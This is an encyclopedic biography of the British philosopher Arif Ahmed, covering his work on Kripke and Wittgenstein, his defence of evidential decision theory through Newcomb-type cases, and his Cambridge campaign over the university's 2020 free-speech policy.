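# Arif Ahmed: philosopher of decision theory and director for free speech at England's university regulator

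## Education, Cambridge posts and the books on Kripke and Wittgenstein

Arif Ahmed, born in Taunton, Somerset, in 1974, is a British philosopher who taught at Cambridge for more than two decades. Philosophers know him mainly as a defender of evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Outside philosophy, he is best known for his work at the Office for Students (OfS), the public body that registers and regulates universities and colleges in England. In 2023 he became its first Director for Freedom of Speech and Academic Freedom. His first three books are about Saul Kripke and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and about whether words mean anything at all.

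### Training and posts

Ahmed lists four degrees in his curriculum vitae: a BA in mathematics from Oxford (1995), an MA in philosophy from Sussex (1996), a PhD in philosophy from Cambridge (2001) and an MSc in economics from Birkbeck College, London (2009). His Cambridge college was Sidney Sussex, according to *Dr Arif Ahmed*, a profile by the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). He was already a lecturer in philosophy when he finished the economics degree.

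Ahmed's move away from mathematics began with two optional logic papers in his final year at Oxford. In *Arif Ahmed interviewed by Richard Marshall*, which predates his 2014 book on decision theory, he recalled that these papers led him to W. V. Quine, then to Bertrand Russell, and then to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He had been puzzled that the axioms of logic in standard textbooks look complicated and lopsided, since laws that hold in every possible world should not be arbitrary. He said the *Tractatus* resolved this puzzle, or at least stopped him worrying about it.

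Cambridge University and its colleges are separate employers, so an academic often holds a post in each. In Ahmed's time the university's ranks rose from lecturer through senior lecturer and reader to professor. A fellow is a senior member of a college and usually teaches its undergraduates. Ahmed was a temporary lecturer at Birmingham in 2000 and moved the same year to Girton College, Cambridge, as a college teaching officer. In 2004 he became a university lecturer and a fellow of Girton. He was promoted to senior lecturer in 2011 and to reader in 2016. He moved to Gonville and Caius College in 2015 as a fellow and college lecturer, and became its Nicholas Sallnow-Smith College Lecturer in 2019. He has been a professor since 2022, according to Eastern Eye's *Arif Ahmed*.

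The University of Cambridge still called him Professor of Philosophy when it announced his OfS appointment in 2023. The student newspaper Varsity described the new job as full-time. It is unclear whether he gave up the Cambridge chair or went on leave.

### *Saul Kripke* (2007)

Kripke (1940–2022) was an American logician and philosopher whose reputation outside formal logic rests on two books, *Naming and Necessity* and *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Ahmed wrote his study of Kripke for students. It has chapters on names, necessity, rule-following and private language, according to the bookseller Fishpond.

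In his work on names, Kripke argued against descriptivism, the theory that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Ahmed illustrated the problem for Marshall with the name "Columbus". Many people could say of Columbus only that he was the first European to visit America. That description probably fits some tenth-century Scandinavian, but these speakers are still talking about a fifteenth-century Italian. Kripke proposed instead that a causal chain connects the name to the man. Somebody christened him, others took up the name, and a later speaker refers to Columbus even if he knows nothing about the chain. Ahmed was not convinced that descriptivists had to concede very much. He thought Kripke's examples might underestimate how much speakers associate with a name. He also thought one could distinguish two kinds of reference, one depending on what is in the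 speaker's head and the other on the causal background, and he was unsure what difference it would make to call either of them the real one.

Ahmed was much less polite about Kripke's work on necessity. In his encyclopedia entry *Kripke, Saul Aaron (1940–2022)*, Ahmed (2017) writes that many philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century held that a thing has its properties necessarily only relative to some way of describing it. Kripke helped to revive Aristotle's idea that things themselves have some properties essentially and others by accident. On this view, Barack Obama might have been a Republican but could not have been a light switch, however we describe him. The evidence for such claims is intuition. Ahmed complained to Marshall that intuitions of this kind are what people say before they have done any thinking, observation or experiment, and he called the metaphysics that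 grew out of them a "disastrous legacy".

The complaint rests on a commitment to empiricism, the view that knowledge comes through the senses. We can perceive what happens in the actual world, but it is hard to see how we could perceive what happens in other possible worlds, and Ahmed concluded that empiricists must in the end reject talk of what might or must have been. His first journal article, published in *Mind* in 2000, already dealt with possibility and necessity. The philosopher Bob Hale had argued that anyone who reasons about alternative possibilities has to hold some truths fixed throughout, and that these are the necessary truths. Ahmed objected that this argument confuses two claims. People must hold some truth fixed each time they reason this way, but it does not follow that they must hold the same truth fixed every time.

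The empiricist must then explain why people think so constantly about unreal possibilities. Ahmed tentatively suggested that doing so makes them prudent. For example, someone who takes $10 now instead of $12 tomorrow will think tomorrow that he would have been better off waiting, and the prospect of that regret makes the short-sighted choice less attractive. Ahmed offered this as the beginning of a theory, and said that his forthcoming book on decision theory would develop it.

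### Plus, quus and the rule-following paradox

The chapter on rule-following deals with what Ahmed regards as Kripke's better argument. Kripke took it from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, without claiming that Wittgenstein would have endorsed his version. It begins with a made-up function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* states as follows:

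x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

If a speaker has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, every sum he has done fits quus as well as plus. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 is just a convenient figure.) Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant quus, and that the answer faithful to his past usage is therefore 5. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but questions what makes it the case that the speaker meant addition rather than quaddition.

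Ahmed retells the puzzle with two pupils who have had the same training. Asked for 57 + 68, one says 125 and the other says 5. The teacher tells the second pupil to do the same as he did with the smaller numbers, and he sincerely replies that he is doing the same. According to Kripke, there need not have been any earlier difference between the pupils, in their training or their inner lives, that makes one of them right.

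The speaker's past sums cannot show that he meant plus rather than quus, since they fit both functions. He may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. A more popular reply is that the speaker meant addition because he was disposed to give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's two objections to this reply. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to have any disposition to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, a disposition settles what a person will say, but the puzzle was about what he ought to say.

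Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word. Kripke found this intolerable, and proposed on Wittgenstein's behalf a "sceptical solution" that accepts there are no such facts but still allows people to talk about meaning. They may properly say that someone means addition by "plus" if his answers agree often enough with those of his community. This account leads to the book's last topic because it implies that a language only one person could understand is impossible.

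Ahmed's own reply concerns one candidate that Kripke dismissed, a distinctive feeling or other introspectible state that goes with understanding "plus". Kripke objected that it is unclear how anyone could work out from a feeling what to say about 68 + 57. He also objected that no inner item can "in itself" settle how to proceed, because it can always be reinterpreted. A mental picture of a cube, for example, would serve just as well for triangular prisms if projected in a deviant way. Ahmed accepted the first objection but rejected the second, using pain as his counterexample in a passage that the web page *The view that introspectible mental states determine meaning* reproduces. A pain in the hand feels as if it is in the hand. How a mere sensation directs attention to one part of space is obscure, but it plainly does, and no reinterpretation would justify pointing to the leg instead. If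 a pain can contain its location, it seems the state that goes with "plus" could also contain the right answers.

Ahmed claimed only that Kripke had failed to show such a state impossible, not that there is one. The analogy will probably not support a stronger claim. A felt location settles only where to attend, whereas the meaning of "plus" has to settle an answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs no one will ever consider. Ahmed has not treated the paradox as solved. In the interview he said that its depth and importance were hard to overstate, and that Kripke had shown that, on certain reasonable assumptions, nothing could oblige a speaker to use a word in one way rather than another. Every use of a word would then be "a leap in the dark".

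Anton Petrenko reviewed the book for Philosophy in Review (2008) and found it "insightful and thorough". He thought the treatment of *Naming and Necessity* was more critical and the chapters on scepticism about meaning more discursive, and he observed that Ahmed aimed to present objections to Kripke rather than refute him. Laurence Goldstein of the University of Kent praised the book's "crystal clear exposition". Both remarks come from promotional copy on Fishpond, which was unlikely to include criticism, but Petrenko's description of the book's aim fits the argument about pain exactly.

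### The two Wittgenstein books of 2010

Ahmed returned to the source of the paradox with two books on the *Philosophical Investigations* in one year. *Wittgenstein's 'Philosophical Investigations': A Reader's Guide* is for students. According to the book site Literal, it covers historical context, key themes, a reading of the text, its reception and further reading. In an endorsement on Hardcover's page for *Wittgenstein's 'Philosophical Investigations'*, Robert Hanna praised it for bringing out both the overall structure of the work and the detailed arguments of its best-known passages. Hanna was not a disinterested judge, since he also wrote a chapter for Ahmed's other book. A Korean translation of the guide appeared in 2013.

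The other book, *Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations: A Critical Guide*, is a collection of new essays for specialists. In his introduction Ahmed distinguishes fifteen topics in the *Investigations*, ten of which the essays cover, and he let the contributors disagree. Hanna reads the opening sections as an attack on Augustine's picture of language, in which words name things, while Michael Luntley denies that there is any such attack. Richard Rorty and Paul Horwich argue over whether philosophy should improve our theories or cure us of wanting them. Ahmed told Marshall that the *Tractatus* leaves out the premises and the *Investigations* leaves out the conclusions. He also said that once he knows what a passage could mean, he cares more about which of the possible meanings, if any, is true than about which one Wittgenstein intended.

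His own chapter, on deductive inference, is written in that spirit. The later Wittgenstein held that we are free to lay down the rules of logic, which need not conform to any prior meaning in our words. Ahmed defends this view with reasoning parallel to the rule-following argument. He then raises the problem of how anyone can discover a valid inference that nobody had noticed if people lay down the rules.

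The premise "Brutus's wife hates Brutus and Brutus killed Brutus" implies that Brutus's wife hates somebody who killed Brutus. To understand the premise, a person only needs to see that it gives Brutus two properties, being hated by his own wife and having killed himself. Cassius might have had both properties too. To see that the conclusion follows, the person has to read the same sentence as giving Brutus the single property of being a killer of Brutus whom Brutus's wife hates. So a person can fully understand the sentence and still miss the inference. This makes it seem as though the meaning had hidden features all along, which is the picture Wittgenstein wanted to get rid of.

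Ahmed's solution draws on what Wittgenstein wrote about "aspect perception", the experience of looking at a drawing of a duck and suddenly seeing a rabbit, although the drawing hasn't changed. Ahmed suggests that logical insight is similar: the thinker sees a familiar sentence under a new aspect, and need not have discovered a hidden part of its meaning. The parallel explains the feeling of discovery, but it is less clear that it explains validity, because a person who sees only the duck has made no mistake, while a person who denies the Brutus inference has. Ahmed thought that Wittgenstein's position survives, though he conceded to Marshall that the matter "isn't straightforward".

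### Religion and the many witnesses

Ahmed is an atheist who has debated religion in public with the Muslim scholar Tariq Ramadan, the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig and Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury. A biographical note to *Fighting for free speech at Cambridge*, an interview by the IEA, a free-market think tank, places his outlook closest to those of David Hume and Friedrich Hayek. He told Marshall that the reasons to think God does not exist are much the same as the reasons to think Father Christmas does not, and that Hume had demolished the main arguments for God's existence. His most technical work on religion, *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, published in *Mind* in 2015, defends Hume's view that it is always more likely that a witness to a miracle is lying or deluded than that the miracle occurred. The standard objection is that enough independent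 witnesses must eventually outweigh any initial doubt. If each report doubles the odds, twenty reports turn odds of a million to one against into slightly better than evens.

Ahmed replied with a thought experiment, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) explains without the formal proof. Hundreds of honest observers sit in sealed cells around a stage, unable to communicate, and each writes down that a man walked on water. Their reports are nevertheless not independent in the sense that the objection needs. If the event was an illusion, the first mistaken report is evidence that the illusion was a good one, which makes a second mistaken report more likely. If a miracle starts with a probability of one in a million, and a trick good enough to fool everybody starts with one in a thousand, the trick remains a thousand times as probable however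 many reports come in, because both predict the same reports. This reasoning depends on the starting probabilities, and somebody who already thought a miracle likelier than a trick would reach the opposite conclusion. Ahmed answers that even believers reject most of the miracle claims they hear. More reports of the same kind will not persuade the sceptic, but different evidence might, such as testimony from people who had stood under the water tank and seen no trickery.

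## The defence of evidential decision theory

Ahmed's work on rational choice concerns what an act indicates to the person who performs it. He made his main case for evidential decision theory (EDT) in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and returned to the subject in an edited volume, *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), and a short book, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021). He argues against causal decision theory (CDT), which most philosophers prefer. According to CDT, one should choose the act expected to cause the best results and ignore what the act merely indicates.

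### Newcomb's problem

An act that causes something good is usually also good news, so the two theories mostly agree. They disagree about a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, having learnt it from the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. He may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, has already predicted his choice. She put the million in the closed box if she predicted that he would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that he would take both. The player knows all this.

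Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, sets out the two formulas. Here a is an act, s is a state of the world that the act cannot causally affect, u is the value of the outcome and P is the agent's own probability:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s given a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

In EDT, the probability of the million depends on the act. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking two boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidentialist therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

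Under causal decision theory (CDT), the million is there with some probability p that the choice cannot change. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on dominance, the principle that one should choose an act if it does better than the alternatives in every possible state. Everybody agrees that this principle needs a restriction. Without one, a climber could justify going without a rope because it would be a waste of money whether or not he falls to his death. Causal theorists say that dominance applies only when the acts have no causal influence on the states. Ahmed says that it applies only when the acts are not evidence about the states. Both rules exclude the climber's argument, but only the causal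 rule permits the argument for taking both boxes, so a two-boxer who appeals to dominance has assumed what he needs to prove.

### Smoking, and the argument from riches

Ahmed's strategy in the 2014 book is to ask what causal information is good for. EDT is the simpler theory, because its followers need to know only what is evidence for what. If attending to causes never improves a decision, there is no reason to build it into the theory. (This suits his empiricism, since the standard versions of CDT rely on claims about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise.)

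The usual counterexamples to EDT are medical. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and smoking. Susan enjoys smoking. Lighting a cigarette would be evidence that she has the lesion, so it seems that under EDT she should abstain, even though abstaining cannot remove a lesion. Ahmed answers with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan knows what she wants. Once she has taken her craving into account as evidence of the lesion, her decision gives no further evidence of it, so under EDT she can smoke.

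The defence fails if the lesion acts on something other than Susan's beliefs and desires, or if she doesn't know what those are. If it altered the way she reasons, for example, her decision would still be evidence about whether she has the lesion, and an evidentialist would have to abstain from smoking. Ahmed replies that real causes of behaviour, such as addictive drugs, probably work through desire.

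Ahmed does accept that the theories can diverge in ordinary life. In one version of the prisoners' dilemma, Alice and Bob can each take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. A follower of CDT takes the $1,000, whereas an evidentialist leaves it if she thinks the other player is more than 50.05% likely to choose as she does, the same threshold as before. So Ahmed also has to show that EDT is the better theory to follow where the two conflict.

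Ahmed's most direct argument is that people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take two average $11,000, so it is hard to see why taking two is rational. Causal theorists have a good answer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper pointed out in 1978 that if somebody rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. James Joyce, who has defended CDT at length, argued in 1999 that the comparison is unfair, because the two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 had an empty closed box and would have got nothing by taking it alone.

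Weirich (2015), in his review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, explains how Ahmed tries to use this answer against followers of CDT. The answer assumes that a choice is irrational if you know that some alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed argues that followers of CDT break this rule themselves in a two-stage game he calls Newcomb-Insurance. The clear box is now empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take one box. Before opening it, the player must bet on the prediction. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

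A follower of CDT may take both boxes and then, sensibly, bet that the predictor was right. He makes $25 whether or not she was. If she was right, the box is empty but he wins the bet. If she was wrong, the $100 covers his $75 loss and leaves $25. He would have made $75 in either case by taking one box and betting that she was wrong.

Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of him, so rationality applies to single choices and not to whole sequences. This gives a motive for the restriction, which Ahmed had doubted a causal theorist could do. But the player still knows he is $50 worse off than he needed to be, and two-boxers make the same kind of complaint about one-boxers.

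### The bet on the past

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are split, and Ahmed wanted a case where people's intuitions would agree. He described one in *Causal Decision Theory Is False* (2010), which he later published as *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), and he also used the case in the book. In it, Alice believes that the past determines everything she does and that she is still free. She must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

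| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Alice cannot change the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so a follower of CDT takes Bet 1. But if Alice takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this before she chooses, so an evidentialist takes Bet 2.

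In the 2010 manuscript Ahmed makes the case more exact. The bettor raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2, and P becomes the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she lowers it. Suppose that P is true. To work out what would happen if she raised her hand, causal theorists usually follow the philosopher David Lewis and imagine a world with the same past until a moment ago, when a tiny violation of the laws occurs, such as one neuron firing that in fact didn't. P is still true in that world, so she collects $10. Ahmed objects that she wins this money in a world where a law of nature has failed. In his view, taking Bet 1 amounts to betting at 10 to 1 that the laws will have been broken within five minutes, when the bettor is certain that they won't be.

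A causal theorist can say that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and that Alice would have lost even more by taking Bet 2 when P was false. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people take two boxes even against a perfect predictor, but everyone he had asked about the bets, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. He adds that only a crank believes in supernatural predictors, while many sensible people believe that their actions are both free and determined.

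Denying that anyone can be both doesn't help either, because Ahmed has a version that doesn't assume determinism. Suppose the laws fix only probabilities, so that some fact Q about the distant past is 20% likely if she takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not, while Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. Bet 1 does better whether or not Q is true, but it loses 20 cents on average, while Bet 2 gains 20 cents.

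In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on the book, Schwarz finds a trick in how Ahmed presents the case. If the bookmaker settles the bets by watching which way the agent's hand moves, then her winnings depend on her hand and not on the past, and CDT also favours lowering it. Ahmed noticed this and offered a version with no bookmaker, in which the agent wants P to be true and also likes raising her hand. Schwarz's intuition about that version, as far as he has one, is that she should raise it. The people in the seminars and pubs had heard the version with a bookmaker, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Ahmed suggests.

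### The bet on the laws

Schwarz is more troubled by the companion case in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). Alice has strong evidence for L, a deterministic system of laws. She must affirm L or deny it, and she wants to say something true. Plainly she should affirm it. CDT appears to favour denial, by the following steps:

- Suppose that the distant past and L together imply that she will deny L. If she affirmed it, with the past held fixed, L would have to be false and so would her statement. Denying L leaves at least a small chance of saying something true.
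- Suppose instead that they imply that she will affirm L. If she denied it, L would have to be false, so her denial would certainly be true. Affirming L is only very likely to be true.

Both of Ahmed's cases rely on the fact that, under determinism, Alice could have acted otherwise only if the past or the laws of nature had been different. The standard form of CDT holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary. In the 2013 paper, Ahmed argued that causal theorists could avoid the problem only by accepting incompatibilism, the view that nobody can be both free and determined.

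Cian Dorr gave another response in 2016, arguing that we should keep the laws fixed and let the past vary, so that if Alice had acted otherwise, the distant past would have been slightly different. This yields Ahmed's preferred answer in both cases. Ahmed objects that theories of this kind no longer deserve to be called causal, because Alice's act does not cause the past to be different. His objection is partly about terminology, but Schwarz, who defends CDT, thinks Ahmed has a point, since nobody would praise Alice for bringing about a better past.

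Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard account of what would have happened, not CDT itself. They offer two repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds so that Alice can consider acting otherwise while the laws stay true. Joyce suggested in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book that the bet on the laws may not be a genuine decision problem, though according to Schwarz, Joyce ended up defending the odd verdict that Alice should deny L. Schwarz is inclined to say there is no fact about what she should do.

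The problem now extends beyond Ahmed's own versions of it. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), used a bet on the laws and a second case to argue that the trouble affects a wide range of theories. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against Elga by treating the laws as a kind of predictor. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, concludes that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, so neither theory is adequate. This seems a fair reading of the intuitions on both sides, and it would support Ahmed's case against CDT but not his defence of EDT. All these papers appeared after Ahmed's 2014 book, in which he dealt with the bookmaker and the perfect predictor.

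Ahmed also looked for bets that someone could actually set up. *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton, 2014) took its bets from quantum physics, where measurements on two separated particles can match in ways that are hard to explain causally. In the version in Ahmed's book, each of two receivers has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no". When the settings differ, the displays agree only 25% of the time. A bet on agreement pays $2, so its expected value is 50 cents. A bet on disagreement pays $1, so its expected value is 75 cents, and an evidentialist chooses it.

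A causal theorist may reason that each particle already has a fixed result for every setting. With three settings and two possible results, at least two of the results must be the same, so some bet on agreement looks at least as good as any bet on disagreement. Ahmed and Caulton say that the conflict arises on three of eight hypotheses about the physics, and concede that it does not arise on the many-worlds interpretation. Critics object that anyone who accepts Ahmed's assumptions about the physics, including an evidentialist, already has beliefs that the experiments contradict.

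### Dicing with Death

"Dicing with Death" (2014) uses a case that involves neither determinism nor quantum physics. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and will wait for you in the city he predicted. If you meet him, you die. He is very good at predicting people's choices but cannot predict a coin toss. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will decide where you go.

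Lu reproduces Ahmed's figures, which put survival at 10 and death at 0. Let p be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT the options are worth:

Aleppo: 10 × (1 − p)

Damascus: 10 × p

Coin: 5 − fee

The values of Aleppo and Damascus always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. The coin is worth less than 5 after the fee, so a follower of CDT will never pay for it. For an evidentialist, choosing either city is almost conclusive evidence that Death is there, so each city is worth about 0. The coin gives an even chance of survival, which is worth almost any fee below 5.

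Causal theorists reply that Ahmed has stopped the deliberation too early. As you lean towards either Damascus or Aleppo, you gain evidence that Death is in that city, and the other starts to look better. You end up exactly undecided, and something other than reasoning has to break the tie. Harper described such an agent as having reasoned himself into becoming a chance device, and someone who is already a chance device would be foolish to pay a merchant for a coin. Ahmed mentions this response in a footnote but treats it as an alternative to CDT.

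Schwarz, in another blog post, *Dicing with death*, points out that everything depends on what Death can predict. Initially, the average results look like this:

| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In Ahmed's case, Death can predict only the tie-break. Schwarz admits that this case is awkward for CDT. On his analysis, no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. But he doubts that tossing the coin is as obviously right as Ahmed thinks. Suppose the fee for tossing it is both your arms. If you are confident that you will toss the coin, you should think Death equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo then offers the same chance of survival without losing your arms.

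Lu tries to explain the intuition away with a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties, but who picks his side as the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks it would be pointless for the kicker to accept a small injury in order to randomise his shot. It isn't clear that this helps CDT, because if the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, randomising raises the chance of scoring from 1% to 50%, and most strikers would probably accept a small injury for that.

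Joyce gave his own answer in the volume that Ahmed edited. Gallow retells it in his review of that volume, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, using two vials, one of them poisoned by a predictor who is right 60% of the time. Joyce says that you should deliberate until you are indifferent between the vials and then pick one without a reason. He suggests that people who want to pay for the coin are thinking of a different problem, in which they first decide whether to use the coin and choose a vial later if they don't. In that problem a follower of CDT does pay. Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, wanted to be convinced but could not see why the two problems should have different answers. In both, declining the coin leads to a pick that is 60% likely to be fatal.

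Others have taken the coin toss as a reason to look for a third theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) propose functional decision theory. Its followers ask which output of their decision procedure would have the best results if it occurred everywhere the procedure is carried out, including in a predictor's model of them.

### The later books

Ahmed wrote the introduction and one chapter of *Newcomb's Problem*. In the introduction he argues that the problem is less exotic than it looks. For example, a person who votes gains evidence that like-minded people are voting too, although one vote will almost never decide an election. His contributors disagree widely, and Gallow complains that they do not even agree on what "Newcomb's problem" means. José Luis Bermúdez takes something like Ahmed's tickle defence much further. He argues that in realistic cases a well-informed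 agent already has any evidence about the prediction that his choice could provide, so EDT and CDT agree. If he is right, the medical examples do not count against EDT, but EDT has no practical advantage over CDT.

Huw Price and Yang Liu argue in the same volume that taking one box causes the predictor to have put the million there. They hold that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means to an end. Ahmed had rejected this way of saving CDT in the 2010 manuscript, because it implies that, under determinism, everything we do influences the distant past. He left the view open to anyone who could accept that consequence.

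*Evidential Decision Theory* is an introduction for newcomers to the debate, with an appendix on the mathematics. Ahmed explains expected value with a choice between bets on two horses. A win on Dunaden is worth 10 to the bettor and has a 25% chance, while a win on Red Cadeaux is worth 8 and has a 75% chance, so their expected values are 2.5 and 6. Evidential and causal decision theory both favour Red Cadeaux, because a small bet neither changes the result of a race nor reveals anything about it.

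## The free speech campaign at Cambridge and the 2023 appointment

Ahmed became known outside philosophy through two disputes at Cambridge, one over a visiting fellowship that the university withdrew in 2019 and the other over the word "respectful" in a policy it drafted in 2020.

### Jordan Peterson's fellowship

The Faculty of Divinity offered the fellowship to Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and controversial critic of transgender rights, and then withdrew it. It was unpaid and would have let him use the libraries and attend seminars, but not lecture. Stephen Toope, the vice-chancellor, said in a statement published by the university that the faculty withdrew the offer after seeing a photograph of Peterson with his arm around a man whose T-shirt read "I'm a proud Islamophobe". He said the faculty's research committee thought this casual endorsement was at odds with its work on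 understanding between faiths. Toope added that robust debate is hardly possible when some people feel attacked for their identity rather than their ideas.

Ahmed thought that Cambridge had punished Peterson for appearing in a photograph. When Peterson finally came to Cambridge in November 2021, at the invitation of James Orr, a member of the same faculty, Ahmed said the university had acted "because of somebody he stood next to", not because of anything Peterson had said or even thought (Varsity, *Jordan Peterson gifted an ‘enormous slab of meat’ for giving lecture*). In an article quoted in The American Conservative's *Jordan Peterson’s Triumphant Return* (2021), Ahmed traced his "long and at first lonely campaign" for free speech at Cambridge to the withdrawn fellowship.

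### "Respectful" or "tolerant"

Cambridge had issued a statement on freedom of speech in 2016, partly because of new legal duties under Prevent, the government's programme against radicalisation. Some academics complained that it did not protect speech clearly enough. A committee of academics and students revised it, and the University Council, which runs Cambridge from day to day, approved the new text in March 2020. In it, the university asked staff, students and visitors to "be respectful of the differing opinions of others" and of their "diverse identities". The text also allowed the university to refuse events that might threaten people's welfare, and its list of possible reasons for refusal was open-ended.

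Ahmed gave his fullest account of what followed in a March 2021 article, *Free Speech Policy* (Ahmed 2021), which makes two objections to the policy's use of the word "respect". First, he argues that to respect something is to appreciate or admire it, and nobody should have to admire false opinions about vaccines, or every political and religious identity "from white nationalism to Islamic fundamentalism". Second, he argues that the word is vague enough to be misused. Almost any serious view is disrespectful to somebody, so a hostile colleague could use the policy as grounds for a complaint, and cautious people would keep quiet to avoid one. In Varsity's *Disagreements emerge amidst ongoing vote on University’s Freedom of Speech stance*, Ahmed asked whether Cambridge could still have the atheist Richard Dawkins as a visiting professor, and whether he could still teach David Hume.

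The first objection depends on a strong reading of "respectful". The council probably meant only that people should be respectful in manner, which is possible even towards an opinion they think is nonsense. The second objection applies even if the council meant only that, because a complainant could still adopt the strong reading, and an administrator could not have told from the text which reading was right.

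Ahmed proposed three amendments:

- The first replaced "respect" with "tolerance", which he defined as a willingness to accept beliefs and behaviour that one disagrees with. A lecturer who attacks a religion but accepts that people will go on practising it is tolerant in this sense.
- The second allowed the university to stop an invited speaker only if the speaker was likely to say something unlawful and there was no other reasonable way to prevent it.
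- The third replaced the open-ended reasons for restricting events with a short closed list, modelled on the University of Chicago's principles on free expression. The list covered speech that breaks the law, defames, threatens, harasses or invades privacy, or is "otherwise directly incompatible with the functioning of the University".

Toope made the case for civility in a statement that the University of Cambridge (2020) published during the voting, although he said that as chair of the council he could not take sides. He wrote that social media and political polarisation had shown that debate without civility can be "hugely damaging" as well as unproductive. Taken with his remarks on Peterson, this amounts to an argument that courtesy increases speech, because people who expect personal attacks stay out of the discussion. The argument is reasonable, and Ahmed's evidence that academics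 keep quiet when they fear hostility gives it some support, but it is an argument for courtesy towards people rather than for the respect for opinions that the draft demanded.

Other opponents disliked both versions. Priyamvada Gopal, a professor in the English faculty, agreed with Ahmed that nobody should have to respect every opinion, but wanted to keep "the right to disinvite bigots as an act of protest". Jason Scott-Warren, a member of the council, told Varsity that withdrawing an invitation does not infringe anyone's right to free speech. The local branch of the University and College Union (UCU), which represents academics, urged its members to reject the amendments. In its motion, the branch objected most to the third amendment, which it thought would let the university restrict events connected with protests or strikes (Cambridge UCU, 2020).

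Ahmed replied that the European Convention on Human Rights protects protest, and that his amendments ruled out only protests that stop others from speaking. This doesn't fully answer the union, because Ahmed himself had argued that vague rules discourage lawful speech whatever the courts would eventually decide, and the phrase "incompatible with the functioning of the University" is also vague.

### The ballot

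Ahmed set out his objections at a university discussion in June 2020. The council rejected all three amendments in September and offered no vote. To force one, he needed the signatures of 25 members of the Regent House, the voting body of Cambridge's academic and senior staff. He recalled asking about 50 people who agreed with him in private but were afraid to sign. Some had applied for promotion or a grant, and others feared a hostile head of department. He told spiked in *‘A climate of fear prevents people from speaking out’* (2020) that he could not say whether such fears were justified, only that they affected what people were willing to do.

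He eventually got the signatures, and voting ran from 27 November to 8 December. Ross Anderson and Julius Grower campaigned with him. Their supporters included the Financial Times, the Cambridge Radical Feminist Network, the former Astronomer Royal Lord Rees and the universities minister. By the time voting began, about 100 academics had publicly backed the first amendment, so people seem to have found it easier to sign once others had.

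The official count, in Cambridge University Reporter's *Elections to the Council in class (b)* (2020), gives 1,686 valid votes. Only 162 people preferred the council's original text, while 1,316 wanted an amended version and 208 wanted neither. The votes on the separate amendments were:

| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "Tolerance" instead of "respect" | 1,378 | 208 |
| Limits on stopping speakers | 1,243 | 311 |
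| Closed list of reasons for restricting events | 1,202 | 342 |

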